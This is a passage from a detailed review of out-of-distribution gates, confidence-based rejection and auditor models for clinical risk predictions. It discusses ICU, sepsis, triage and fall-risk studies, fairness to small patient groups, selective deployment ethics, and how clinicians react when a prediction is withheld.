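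The cardiac surgery results are the most problematic for a gate. The OLVG model was trained on thousands of cardiac surgery patients, yet it overestimated risk almost fourfold in such patients at Amsterdam UMC. The Maasstad model was trained on none and overestimated their risk less than threefold, although it ranked them worse. Dam and colleagues point to OLVG's mostly minimally invasive surgery and to each hospital's own discharge protocols as possible reasons. An input-based gate would be much more likely to reject these patients for the Maasstad model than for the OLVG model, even though the OLVG model's predicted risks were further off.

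Dam and colleagues then measured how AUROC varied with OOD score, which they computed using an autoencoder trained on the pooled data. As scores rose, AUROC stayed fairly stable for the pooled model and the single-hospital external models, while the local model's AUROC started higher and declined. Above the 99th percentile of OOD scores, AUROC fell by similar amounts for all the models.

A new hospital would install the pooled model and the pooled detector, so their result matters most. Over most of the range, the model did not rank patients worse as the OOD score rose, which gives little support for rejecting 5% or 10% of patients. Its ranking did get worse above the 99th percentile, which supports rejecting only about the top 1%, but this evidence comes from few patients. One percent of Amsterdam UMC's 15,328 patients is about 153 people, and at the hospital's average rate nine of them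 would have been readmitted or died.

The local model's decline is weak evidence for a gate because the score measured distance from other hospitals' data. After the researchers excluded cardiac surgery patients, all the models performed comparably. Part of the local model's advantage probably came from separating low-risk cardiac surgery patients from everyone else, and its most important input was whether staff had measured a particular heart enzyme. Patients are easier to rank by risk in a band of OOD scores that includes both groups than in a band that includes only one. Plotting AUROC by OOD score also wouldn't reveal an error like the fourfold overestimate if it affected everyone in the band equally.

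Cardiac surgery patients also accounted for much of the difference between the Maasstad and OLVG detectors in how unfamiliar they scored each patient. On OLVG's patients, the two detectors' scores had a correlation of 0.48, which rose to 0.87 without the cardiac surgery patients. A fixed rule could have excluded that group from the Maasstad model without a detector.

A model's performance can also drop when the new patients look similar to the original ones. In *Predicting Readmission or Death After Discharge From the ICU*, de Hond, Kant and colleagues (2023) applied the original Amsterdam model in Leiden, where patients were similar in age, sex and body mass index. The AUROC was 0.78 in Amsterdam and 0.72 in Leiden, and retraining on Leiden's records raised the Leiden figure to 0.79. Rejecting the most unusual Leiden patients would probably have recovered little of that loss.

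Dam and colleagues suggest that a high out-of-distribution (OOD) score could prompt clinicians to treat a prediction with caution or disregard it. *Evaluation of Clinical Implementation of Machine Learning Based Decision Support*, a registry entry for a pilot study of Pacmed Critical (ClinicalTrials.Veeva), lists OOD detection among the features that developers would improve during the pilot, but does not state that the software would withhold a prediction.

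### Checking a prediction against a second model

Myers and colleagues wanted a warning that a hospital could compute without the original training records. They tested it on the GRACE score, which estimates the risk of death within six months of a heart attack or unstable angina. The method has four steps:

1. Fit one multivariate normal distribution to the training patients who died and another to those who survived.
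2. Draw a million or more simulated patients from each distribution and run them through the risk model.
3. For each predicted risk ŷ, calculate β, the frequency of that prediction among simulated deaths divided by its frequency among simulated survivors.
4. Combine β with the overall death rate π to get a second estimate of risk, and take the difference:

U = | πβ / (πβ + 1 − π) − ŷ |

If 7.5% of patients die and a prediction of 40% is five times as common among simulated deaths as among simulated survivors, the second estimate is 29% and U is 0.11. A U of 0.11 is roughly the cut-off for the most unreliable 1% of GRACE predictions.

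The test used 29,286 patients whose data had not been used to develop GRACE. In the top 1%, GRACE underestimated the risk of death, the Brier score was higher even after the correction for death rate, and the AUROC was lower. An existing alternative, the trust score, compares a patient's distance from training patients who had the predicted outcome with the distance from those who had the other outcome. The 1% of patients with the lowest trust scores had about the same error and AUROC as everyone else.

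These results support U less than they seem to, because U depends on the patient's data only through the predicted risk, ŷ. Two patients with the same predicted risk always get the same U, however unusual one of them is, so U cannot detect unusual patients. U instead selects patients at certain levels of predicted risk. Patients with similar predicted risks are hard to rank against one another, which would lower the AUROC in the top 1% even if the predictions were right.

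The underestimated risk is a real error, but if predictions near some level are too low on average, Myers and colleagues could have recalibrated the model at that level without withholding any predictions. Their p-values, many far below 0.0001, overstate the certainty of the results because they come from comparing 100 resamples of the same patients as if each were a separate experiment.

The team also built a model of in-hospital stroke, which affected 85 of 16,618 patients. The model again underestimated risk in the top 1% and had a lower AUROC there, but the increase in error was not statistically significant. At the average rate, 1% of those patients (about 166 people) would include about one who had a stroke.

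### Rejection by confidence in intensive care

Rejecting predictions by the model's own confidence, the other rule in the comparison, can do worse than rejecting them at random. In *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026) used intensive care records and chest X-rays from Boston to predict which of 25 conditions a patient had. They withheld the predictions closest to 50% first, recalculated the AUROC as coverage fell, and averaged it across coverage levels. Random rejection would leave the AUROC roughly unchanged.

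| Model | AUROC, all patients | Average AUROC as coverage falls |
|---|---|---|
| Records only | 0.681 | 0.625 |
| X-rays only | 0.654 | 0.643 |
| Both | 0.739 | 0.705 |
| Both, with more training weight on rare conditions | 0.742 | 0.764 |

For the first three models, rejecting the least confident predictions made the average ranking worse. Lechuga López and colleagues attribute this to severe miscalibration among patients with the condition. For the model that used both sources, the average gap between predicted probability and outcome was 2 percentage points overall but 49 points among those patients, and conditions with larger gaps had worse results under rejection.

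That gap is large for any rare condition, however, because the researchers measured it only among patients who had the condition. If a condition affects 7% of patients and a model predicts a 7% risk for everyone, the model is perfectly calibrated, yet the gap is 93 points among patients with the condition and 7 points among the rest. For one of the 25 conditions, the records-only model had a gap of 92 points among patients with the condition and 7 points among the rest, but an overall gap of 0.6 points.

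A simpler explanation, illustrated in the table of 1,000 patients above, is that when an outcome is rare, the predictions closest to 50% are mostly the highest ones. Rejecting them removes the patients who are easiest to tell apart from the rest, so in that table the AUROC falls from 0.78 to 0.67 even though the model is perfect. The last row of the intensive care table fits this explanation. Extra weight on rare conditions raised the overall calibration gap from 2 to 5 points, but the average AUROC under rejection improved. With inflated probabilities, the patients near 50% may be in the middle of the ranking, so rejecting them leaves those ranked highest and lowest.

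Under either explanation, a confidence rule for a rare outcome withholds predictions mainly from the patients most likely to have it. A fair comparison between a confidence rule and a gate should therefore count the patients with the outcome who get no prediction under each. The Boston study cannot provide this comparison because all its test patients came from the same source as its training patients.

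### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

Some researchers think that judging a safety mechanism by how well it detects unfamiliar inputs is a mistake from the start. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that its job is to catch wrong outputs. They define a model's scope as the inputs it gets right:

D = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) }

Here Ω(x) is the true answer. (This differs from the written scope that a hospital sets in advance, because it depends on the model's actual mistakes.)

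A gate can reject correct predictions and pass wrong ones, as the first section explained, and in tests on photographs even perfect OOD detectors did both. One image classifier was right on 94% of ordinary pictures and 80% of moderately brightened ones. A perfect detector of brightened pictures would have withheld four correct answers for every wrong one. Guérin and colleagues also simulated perfect detectors for 27 sets of unfamiliar images and two networks. When the unfamiliar images belonged to new categories, the detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in most experiments, and it missed more when the images were altered versions of familiar ones. In hospitals, the share of errors missed could be much larger, as in the earlier example of 10,000 patients, because most patients resemble those in the training data.

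The choice of test also changed which of six detectors looked best. The paper recommends fitting the detector only on training examples that the model gets right, which raised the share of errors caught by one detector from 75% to 77%. COMPOSER's developers selected its reference records in a similar way.

Research on safety-critical systems has also adopted this view. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) judges a detector by whether it rejects wrong predictions and accepts correct ones, whether or not the input is familiar. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which studies camera-based aircraft landing, treats OOD detection as at best a rough proxy for detecting errors.

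Deciding what to reject may be harder with health records than with photographs of new categories. A classifier of cats and dogs is always wrong about a frog, so rejecting the frog loses no correct predictions. An unfamiliar patient still either develops sepsis or doesn't, and the risk model may predict that well. Such patients are more like brightened photographs, where detectors that perfectly identified the altered images also rejected correct predictions.

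Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object on different grounds in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They argue that common methods don't measure unfamiliarity, since a classifier learns only what separates its own categories. When they trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs, Mahalanobis distance on its internal features had an AUROC of 0.54, because training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats. Low confidence can reflect ambiguity instead of novelty, for example when a familiar picture contains two objects. Disagreement between the members of an ensemble would disappear with unlimited training data, although unfamiliar inputs would still exist.

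A separate gate on the inputs avoids these faults, but Li and colleagues also criticise density models. Suppose a standardised lab value averages 0 in familiar patients and 2 in unfamiliar ones, with an SD of 1 in both groups. A perfect density model of the familiar patients ranks people by their distance from 0 in either direction and has an AUROC of 0.86. Treating higher values as less familiar gives 0.92. This rule does better because it relies on knowing that unfamiliar patients tend to have higher values, which a hospital seldom knows in advance.

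### Replies to the objection

Detecting errors instead of unfamiliarity is hard when the prediction is a probability. A predicted risk of 17% is not wrong just because the patient develops sepsis, and nobody can observe the patient's true risk. If a team labels each prediction right or wrong by the outcome, "errors" will be most common among patients with predicted risks near the alert threshold or near 50%, even when the model is perfect. A detector trained on such labels would learn ambiguity rejection. A team can find a risk model's errors only by comparing predictions with known outcomes across groups of patients.

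Another reason to use a gate is that a model's validation results describe only patients like those in the validation data. For a patient unlike any of them, the model has no measured error rate. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications* calls the detection of such cases "a crucial safety check". This is a reasonable argument for limiting the model to the kinds of patients it was validated on, but a hospital still needs outcome data before it can say that rejection reduces errors.

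Azizmalayeri and colleagues base the decision to use a gate on measured performance. If performance falls sharply as patients become less familiar, the hospital should flag those patients. If it stays stable, the model may transfer well enough without a gate. One external dataset is not enough to establish that, however, because unfamiliar patients differ from one another as well as from the training data.

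Li and colleagues suggest that for mild shifts, such as images from a different hospital, a model that handles the change is often better than a detector that flags it. The intensive care results partly support this. Pooling data from two hospitals raised the AUROC at Amsterdam UMC only from 0.705, with the better single-hospital model, to 0.711, but retraining in Leiden recovered all the lost performance. Retraining needs many local patients with known outcomes. A gate is most useful for groups too small to retrain on, but these groups also have too few outcomes to show whether rejecting their predictions made anyone safer.

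## Which patients are rejected, and whether that is fair

A gate is most likely to mistakenly reject patients from the small groups that most need protection from a risk model that fits them badly.

### Why small groups lose more predictions

A detector learns what is usual from all the training patients together, so a group that makes up 5% of them has little influence on what counts as usual. Suppose 5% of a ward's patients have a chronic lung disease that keeps their average blood carbon dioxide 1.5 SDs above everyone else's, with the same spread. These patients are in-distribution because the training data included such patients, but they move the overall average by only 0.075 SDs. A gate that scores distance from that average and passes 95% of the other patients will pass only 70% of the lung patients.

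| | Large group | Lung patients | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Rejected | 475 | 150 | 625 |
| Coverage | 95% | 70% | 93.75% |

The lung patients make up 5% of the ward but 24% of the rejections, even though overall coverage looks high and the overall false rejection rate of 6.25% is close to a 5% target.

A more flexible density model doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the lung patients' values were so different that they formed a separate cluster. With 1/19 as many patients as the large group, their cluster would have 1/19 the density at its centre, which adds log 19, or 2.9, to the OOD score. With one normally distributed measurement, a gate that passes 95% of the large group rejects any patient whose score is more than 1.9 above the score at that group's centre, so it would reject every lung patient, including the most typical one.

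Autoencoder results from the 2023 intensive care benchmark, which used real patient records, allow a rough estimate of differences in rejection rates between patient groups. If scores are normally distributed, a gate that rejects 5% of cardiac-unit patients would reject about 31% of patients from the hospital's other units, and one that rejects 5% of white patients would reject about 7% of patients of other ethnicities. The training data for each detector included nobody from the second group in its comparison, so the gaps should be smaller when the data include both groups. A hospital that checks coverage only by age, sex and ethnicity could miss the largest gaps, which may be between diagnoses or wards.

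Lower coverage is worth accepting only if the gate withholds bad predictions. Suppose the risk model is wrong for 10% of the large group and 20% of the lung patients, and that within each group the OOD score is unrelated to the errors. The gate then leaves both error rates unchanged, and 120 of the 150 rejected lung patients lose a correct prediction. The overall error rate still falls slightly, from 10.5% to 10.4%, because fewer of the released predictions are for lung patients. Reporting coverage and error rate for each group would show this, although the estimates will be imprecise. With 100 lung patients in the test set, a measured coverage of 70% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points.

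### When rejection widens accuracy gaps

The best-known evidence on how rejection affects different groups concerns rejection by confidence. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), Jones, Sagawa and colleagues chose five datasets in which a misleading cue usually accompanies the right answer. They divided each dataset into groups by cue and answer, then tracked the group with the lowest accuracy as the model withheld more of its least confident predictions.

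| Dataset | Task | Misleading cue | Accuracy in the worst group as coverage falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, 202,599 photos | Hair colour | Gender | Falls |
| Waterbirds, 11,788 photos | Waterbird or landbird | Background | Rises and falls |
| CheXpert-device, 156,848 X-rays | Fluid around the lung | Chest drain or other device | Rises and falls |
| CivilComments, 448,000 comments | Toxic or not | Mention of Christianity | Rises and falls |
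| MultiNLI, 412,349 sentence pairs | Whether one sentence follows from the other | Negation words | Rises slowly |

Average accuracy improved on all five datasets. On MultiNLI, cutting coverage to 50% raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the next group's from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. According to the team's Stanford AI Lab post, on the three datasets with mixed results, the worst group's accuracy rose by no more than 10 points at any coverage high enough for reliable estimates.

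In the X-ray example, a model can learn to look for a chest drain because doctors often use one to treat fluid around the lung. The model then does worst on patients who have fluid but no drain, many of whom are still untreated. Images of these patients made up 5,467 of the 112,100 training images, or about 5%. The researchers had selected the training images so that the device and the diagnosis were either both present or both absent in 90% of them, which makes the cue stronger than it would be in ordinary hospital data.

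Jones and colleagues explain these results with the margin, which is the model's confidence when a prediction is right and minus the confidence when it is wrong. Confidence is 0 at a probability of 50%. If F(τ) is the share of a group's margins at or below τ, then accuracy with a confidence threshold of τ is

A(τ) = (1 − F(τ)) / (F(−τ) + 1 − F(τ))

The main theorem covers symmetric margin distributions that are "left-log-concave", meaning that the logarithm of F is concave up to the mean. Normal distributions qualify. For these, raising the threshold always improves a group's accuracy if it was at least 50% without rejection, and always worsens it if it was below 50%. With normal margins and an SD of 1, for example:

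| Average margin in the group | Accuracy, no rejection | Accuracy at τ = 1 | Coverage at τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.1% | 95.6% | 52.3% |
| 0.25 | 59.9% | 68.2% | 33.2% |
| −0.25 | 40.1% | 31.8% | 33.2% |

The last group gets worse because its confident predictions are wrong more often than its less confident ones. The middle group improves, but its gap with the first group grows from 24 to 27 points, and it also loses more coverage.

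The paper then compares rejection by the real models with a group-neutral benchmark, which keeps the same total numbers of right and wrong predictions but draws them at random from all groups. The real models did worse than this benchmark for the worst group. To match it, the worst group would need a much higher share of borderline predictions than the others. For example, if 20% of predictions are wrong in the worst group and 5% are wrong in the other groups, the density of predictions around 50% has to be at least four times as high in the worst group.

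None of this theory applies directly to a gate, because a gate's score doesn't depend on the risk model's confidence. A gate may even fail in the opposite way. Rejection by confidence lets through confident errors in the worst group, while a gate tends to withhold predictions from a small group whether they are right or wrong. A gate also wouldn't obviously help the untreated patients in the X-ray example. X-rays without a drain are common, and these patients are set apart by their diagnosis, which isn't available to a gate in advance. As with rejection by confidence, though, the average can improve while a group gains nothing or loses.

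### Falls among under-represented patients

Azizmalayeri's Amsterdam thesis includes the health-record study closest to this question, a chapter on how under-represented patients affect fall prediction. According to the public abstract, fall-risk predictions were worse for OOD patients, which could affect fall prevention. The chapter is under embargo until 3 July 2028, so there are no public figures for how much worse the predictions were, which groups were affected or what share of each group a gate would reject.

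A drop in performance among OOD patients would support caution with their predictions. But if these patients fall more often, some measures would look worse even for a perfect model, as with the heart-valve patients in the previous section. Even a real drop wouldn't show that withholding predictions helps, because that depends on how well staff judge fall risk without the model.

### Remedies and what they cost

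Some gaps between groups don't need to be corrected. *What makes clinical machine learning fair?* (2025) advises developers to consider the size of a disparity, the number of people affected and the risk to them, because a statistically significant difference can be too small to matter. By that standard, a hospital could ignore a gap between 95% coverage in one group and 94% in another, but not a gap between 95% and 70%.

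The most direct remedy is to set a separate threshold for each group. Passing 95% of the lung patients requires raising their threshold from 2.0 to 3.1 SDs from the overall average. However, this also passes more lung patients who really are unfamiliar. If a new illness raised their carbon dioxide by a further 2 SDs, the original gate would reject 93% of them and the adjusted one 64%. The adjusted gate would also pass a lung patient whose carbon dioxide was 2 SDs below the overall average, which is 3.4 SDs below normal for that disease. A separate detector for the group would fix this, but only with enough lung patients to train it.

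Small groups also make thresholds unreliable. With about 60 reference patients, a threshold meant to reject 5% of a group could reject from 1% to 12%. And the record has to show who belongs to the group, which rules out groups defined by an outcome not yet known.

A patient can belong to several groups at once, such as women over 80 with kidney failure, and separate thresholds may then conflict. Casacuberta and Kanade (2025), in *Selective Omniprediction and Fair Abstention*, offer guarantees that hold inside every group on a list, however much the groups overlap. The risk model h has to be calibrated overall and "multiaccurate", which means that for every group

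|E[g(x)(y − h(x))]| ≤ ε

where g(x) is 1 for members and 0 for everyone else, and y is the outcome. A rule based on the costs of errors and abstentions then decides which predictions to withhold. Casacuberta and Kanade prove that it abstains close to optimally within each group as well as overall.

The average in that condition is over all patients, so the guarantee is weaker for smaller groups. With ε at 0.01, the average prediction for a group that makes up 5% of patients could be off by 0.01 / 0.05, or 20 percentage points. Reducing that to 2 points requires an ε of 0.001, which raises the bound on training steps a hundredfold because the bound grows with 1/ε². The method also requires a list of the groups beforehand and outcome data for them. The paper's experiments use only synthetic data. The rule withholds predictions in a single range of predicted risk, so it handles ambiguous cases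 but doesn't detect patients unlike those in the training data. Abstaining optimally within each group also doesn't make coverage equal across groups.

Improving the risk model itself avoids some of these problems. Jones and colleagues retrained their models to minimise the loss in whichever group was doing worst. Accuracy in the worst group then rose consistently as coverage fell, although small gaps remained on Waterbirds and the X-rays. The method needs a group label for every training case.

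Collecting more data helps both the risk model and the gate. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* (2026) describes a study in which further training on diverse, curated images closed a performance gap between light and dark skin. In the lung example, fitting the gate to equal numbers of patients from both groups would move the average to the midpoint and give the groups equal coverage. But to pass 95% of each group, this simple gate would have to accept a wider range, and it would then miss someone from the large group whose carbon dioxide was 3 SDs too high. For rare diseases, finding the patients may take years.

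### The dispute over selective deployment

Until better data exist, someone has to decide whether to use a model's predictions for groups in which it performs poorly. In *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare*, Vandersluis and Savulescu (2024) compare delaying a model until it works for everyone, releasing it to everyone at once, and releasing it only to groups for whom it works well. They argue that the last option is sometimes right.

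Their first case is a Cambridge model of breast cancer prognosis, built on data from almost a million women. About one man develops breast cancer for every 100 women, and the disease differs enough between the sexes that the developers excluded men. Vandersluis and Savulescu defend the exclusion because delaying the model would have hurt many women without helping any men. They add that the excluded men are no worse off than before, and that a model trained on very few men could have harmed them.

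The second case is harder because the excluded group has also suffered historic injustice. Google trained a skin-disease model on 16,530 samples, of which 46 came from patients with the darkest of six skin types, and validated it on 4,146 samples, of which only 1 came from such a patient. Melanoma is about 30 times rarer in dark-skinned patients, but poor access to care and distrust of research also help explain the missing data. Vandersluis and Savulescu conclude that if such an app helped light-skinned patients and harmed dark-skinned ones, developers should offer it only to the first group for now. The developers would have to explain the exclusion openly, make ordinary diagnosis easier for the excluded patients to get, and collect the missing data urgently. If the app raised more false alarms among dark-skinned patients but still helped them overall, everyone should have it, along with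 accuracy figures for their own group.

One objection to selective deployment is that it makes people who are already worse off wait longest. Vandersluis and Savulescu reply with the philosopher Derek Parfit's view that benefits to the worse off should count for more, but not without limit. *Medical artificial intelligence and the right to health* (2026) sets a stricter test, under which better average outcomes are not enough if the people left worse off come disproportionately from disadvantaged groups. Selective deployment can pass that test only if excluded patients keep care at least as good as before.

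Feldblyum Le Blevennec (2025), in *Selective Deployment of AI in Healthcare*, doubts that patients excluded from algorithmic care will keep receiving good care in the long run. People with rare diseases may depend on human experts indefinitely, and that expertise could decline once algorithms handle most cases. Exclusion would then leave these patients worse off, even though no algorithm made an error about them. Feldblyum Le Blevennec therefore treats preserving the expertise as a condition of ethical deployment.

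Others worry more about denying patients a tool that could help them. *The Permissibility of Biased AI in a Biased World* (2024) defends using an AI screening tool for diabetic eye disease in Singapore even though it performs unequally across groups, arguing that every group benefits. Patients denied a flawed tool may also get no care at all, since an estimated 3 billion people lack adequate access to dermatology.

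Which of these positions is right depends on whether patients in the rejected group would do better with the model or without it. Suppose a sepsis model finds 80% of cases in the large group and 65% among the lung patients. If doctors working alone would find 55% of the lung patients' cases in time, withholding the model harms those patients. If doctors alone would find 75% but become less watchful when they see a low prediction, using the model may harm them. The 15-point gap between the groups is the same in both scenarios, so it doesn't show whether the lung patients are better off with the model.

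Abdulrahman and Trengove (2025), in *Levelling up as a fair solution in AI enabled cancer screening*, would lower the group's alert threshold instead of excluding the group. They cite bowel cancer screening, where a test for blood in the stool misses more cancers in women. Sweden refers women at 40 µg/g and men at 80, which has made detection more equal but has also led to more colonoscopies that find nothing. They limit the proposal to groups with known underdiagnosis, and prefer it where follow-up is low-risk and a clinician checks each referral. The proposal also requires a model that ranks the group's members reasonably well, because if the ranking is no better than chance, a lower threshold only adds referrals at random.

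Companies may also invest less in minority groups if they can sell a version for the majority first. Vandersluis and Savulescu accept this risk and want regulators to require a scientific reason for each exclusion and a timely plan to end it.

A gate may also fail to exclude the right patients. Vandersluis and Savulescu suggest using OOD detectors to exclude groups that no simple rule can identify, but they doubt the detectors' reliability and would delay deployment if no workable method of exclusion exists. Goetz, Seedat and colleagues (2024), including Vandersluis, warn in *Generalization* that a detector can fail on exactly the patients who most need protection, and that marginalised groups could be excluded repeatedly. They recommend keeping a human involved whenever the result affects individual patients, and sending excluded patients to an expert clinician.

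The gate in the lung example matches none of the options in this debate. If the risk model harms lung patients, 70% of them still receive its predictions, and if it helps them, 30% lose that help without being told why or promised a fix. A hospital that knows whether the model harms or helps these patients can do better, either with a fixed rule that excludes the whole group if it harms them or with a threshold that lets most of them through if it helps.

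## What happens after a prediction is withheld

Supporters of gates usually assume that clinicians who are told there is no prediction will decide as they would have without the model. This assumption underlies the calculations in earlier sections in which rejected patients receive ordinary care. If an abstention changes how clinicians judge a patient, a gate can cause harm even when it rejects exactly the right cases.

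### A test with 259 clinicians

Researchers tested the assumption on 259 US hospital clinicians, mostly attending physicians, with some nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Each clinician read nine written cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure, judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were, and chose treatments. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's record to determine the correct diagnoses.

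The first three cases came without AI. In the other six, a decision tool scored each disease from 0 to 100, and three of those six included at least one prediction that the researchers knew to be mostly wrong. The study randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every prediction. For the other 134, the tool withheld the wrong predictions and indicated that it was deferring to the clinician. This group first had to pass a check that they understood a deferral meant the tool was giving no opinion either way.

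The table covers only the diseases for which the tool's prediction was mostly wrong.

| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis correct | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Disease absent but diagnosed | 28% | 44% | 21% |
| Disease present but missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Treatment correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatment not needed but given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
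| Treatment needed but not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding incorrect predictions restored nearly all of the lost accuracy in diagnosis and a little under half of the lost accuracy in treatment. It also returned unneeded treatment to its level without AI.

The missed treatments are evidence against withholding predictions. Clinicians missed 42% of needed treatments after a deferral, about the same as when they saw the wrong prediction and significantly more than the 31% they missed with no AI. The rise in missed diagnoses, from 39% to 46%, was not statistically significant. All these clinicians had passed the check that they understood what a deferral meant, so explaining it once is evidently not enough to prevent these misses.

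The researchers suggest that clinicians may have read "no prediction" as "no disease". The scores still on the screen may also have drawn attention away from the missing one. The first explanation would apply to a sepsis gate, but the second wouldn't, because the gate withholds its only output. Experience with decision support may help. Missed treatments rose from 35% to 37% among the 78 clinicians who had used it before, compared with 30% to 43% among the other 181. But the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the study was too small to compare subgroups reliably.

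These results also give a rough idea of how selective a gate has to be. The researchers withheld predictions that they already knew were wrong, which no hospital can do, and this raised treatment accuracy by about 5 points (from 50% to 55%). Showing predictions that were mostly right raised it from 76% to 81%, so withholding a right prediction would lose about 5 points, even if clinicians returned to their unaided accuracy. On those figures, withholding improves treatment accuracy only if more than half of the withheld predictions are wrong. For diagnosis, the gain is 9 points and the loss is 6, so more than 40% would have to be wrong. In the earlier example of 10,000 patients, only 18% of the predictions that the better gate withheld were wrong. These estimates are imprecise (the 95% interval for treatment accuracy after an abstention runs from 40% to 69%), and the calculation treats an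 unneeded treatment as no worse than a missed one.

Participants worked from written cases, so they couldn't examine the patient, repeat a test or ask a colleague, as clinicians often do when they are unsure. They saw the tool in only six cases, so the study can't show how they would behave after months of abstentions. Everyone did the cases without AI first, so tiredness could explain part of the rise in missed treatments, though not the difference between the two randomised groups. The tool also withheld wrong predictions, not predictions for unfamiliar patients, and a doctor might be more careful with an unfamiliar patient, such as an infant on an adult ward, whatever the tool displays.

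### Auditor models in two emergency departments

Whether withholding helps also depends on whether the model or the clinician is better at the task. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) explored this in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, using emergency department records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center (about 60,000 visits) and a Boston hospital (more than 360,000). One model predicted at triage whether a patient would go to intensive care within 24 hours or die, and another predicted at discharge whether the patient would return within 30 days. An auditor model suppressed predictions that were likely to be wrong or very uncertain. The auditor learns from the risk model's errors or uncertainty, so it is a dependent rejector, not a gate.

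The study simulated clinicians' responses to predictions instead of recruiting clinicians. The original judgements came from the records and consisted of the urgency score at triage and the decision to admit or discharge. Fixed rules determined when a simulated clinician would change them. The simulated clinician accepted a prediction only if it was more serious than the original judgement. It always accepted such a prediction if the patient was elderly, took many medicines, had at least five chronic conditions or had come in with a severe complaint. For all other patients, the probability of acceptance was 20%.

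The table gives AUROCs for a realistic risk model. The last column covers three versions of the auditor.

| Task | Model alone | Clinician alone | Clinician sees all predictions | Auditor suppresses some |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, Vanderbilt | 0.868 | 0.772 | 0.796 | 0.773–0.784 |
| Triage, Boston | 0.881 | 0.804 | 0.837 | 0.806–0.811 |
| Discharge, Vanderbilt | 0.814 | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.905–0.914 |
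| Discharge, Boston | 0.829 | 0.927 | 0.821 | 0.885–0.917 |

At triage, where the model was better than the clinicians, suppression lost at least half of the improvement the model offered. At discharge, where the clinicians were better, suppression prevented most of the damage from bad advice. Discharge at Vanderbilt was the only setting in which a clinician with an audited model did better than the clinician alone, the model alone and the clinician who saw every prediction.

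Brown and colleagues also tested an artificial model that looked up the right answer and returned it 95% of the time. For triage at Vanderbilt, showing all its predictions gave an AUROC of 0.941, and suppression lowered this to between 0.772 and 0.842, depending on the auditor. The lowest figure equals the clinicians' own AUROC, so the auditor that produced it presumably suppressed every prediction that would have changed a decision.

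The discharge results need some caution. About half of the patients are labelled as returning within 30 days, and the clinicians' choice between admission and discharge predicted this label with an AUROC above 0.90. Both figures are surprisingly high, and the label may partly reflect the clinicians' decision.

The simulation also assumes that the clinician's original judgement stands unchanged when the auditor suppresses a prediction, an assumption that the study of 259 clinicians called into question. If real clinicians become less likely to treat after an abstention, the results in the last column are too optimistic. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that they did not model how users interpret a missing prediction, and they propose a trial with three arms: all predictions shown, some suppressed, and none shown.

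They measured fairness by comparing error rates between two groups at a time:

unfairness = ½ |difference in true positive rate| + ½ |difference in false positive rate|

If clinicians find 80% of cases in one group and 70% in the other, with false positive rates of 10% and 14%, the measure is ½ × 0.10 + ½ × 0.04 = 0.07. The study added up this measure for race, age and gender. Where the model was more accurate than the clinicians, at least one form of suppression was as fair as the clinicians alone, or fairer. Where the clinicians were more accurate, they were either fairer than at least one form of suppression or not significantly different from it. With the realistic model, suppression was often fairer than showing every prediction.

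That is mildly reassuring about the final decisions. But the measure wouldn't detect a gate that withholds 30% of predictions for lung patients and 5% for everyone else, as long as clinicians compensated for the missing predictions.

### What staff see in place of the prediction

Shashikumar and colleagues admit that it is "not readily obvious" how staff's response to a case COMPOSER labels "indeterminate" should differ from their response to a low risk score. A hospital could show nothing, state that there is no prediction, give a reason for withholding it, show the score with a warning, or switch to a simpler score.

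Showing nothing is the worst choice for an alert system, because staff can't distinguish a rejected patient from one with a low predicted risk. If the gate silently rejects the infant in the first section, the nurse sees no alert, just as if the gate had accepted the model's 4% prediction.

The most direct comparison of saying nothing with stating that a prediction was withheld comes from a study of wildlife photographs. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked 198 people recruited online whether there was an animal in each of 80 pictures that an AI system had found too uncertain to classify. Each person saw 20 pictures in each of four formats. The figures below show the share of correct answers, and those in the right-hand column are calculated from averages in the paper.

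| | AI's prediction hidden | AI's prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| No notice | 58.4% | about 56.5% |
| Notice that the AI deferred | 61.9% | about 59% |

The notice helped, perhaps because people realised that the picture was hard and looked more closely. The clinicians in the respiratory failure study also rated cases as harder after an abstention, yet they missed more treatments, so thinking a case is hard doesn't guarantee a better decision.

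Showing the uncertain prediction made people less accurate overall, but the effect depends on how often the prediction is right. Without a notice, showing it raised accuracy by 5.1 points on pictures that the AI had classified correctly and lowered it by 8.7 points on the rest. Bondi and colleagues had chosen the pictures so that the AI was right on exactly half. With the same two effects, showing the prediction would have raised overall accuracy if the AI had been right on more than 63% of the pictures. The predictions that a gate withholds may well be right more often than that, in which case hiding them lowers accuracy.

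An abstention can also affect how people treat later advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave 455 people eight personal finance decisions. For one group, the AI displayed "No advice available" on two of them. Everyone received sound advice on the last two decisions. Among people who rated their financial skill highly, 53% of those who had seen abstentions switched to the AI's recommendation, compared with 38% of those who always received advice. Among the others, acceptance was 68% with abstentions and 73% without, a difference small enough to be chance.

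Doctors may respond like the self-rated experts, which would favour explicit abstention. However, on the two decisions where the AI abstained for one group, it recommended a different, equally good option to the group that always received advice. Some confident participants may have lost patience with advice that seemed to contradict them. The abstentions were also random, so the experiment did not test whether people trust a gate that rejects the right cases.

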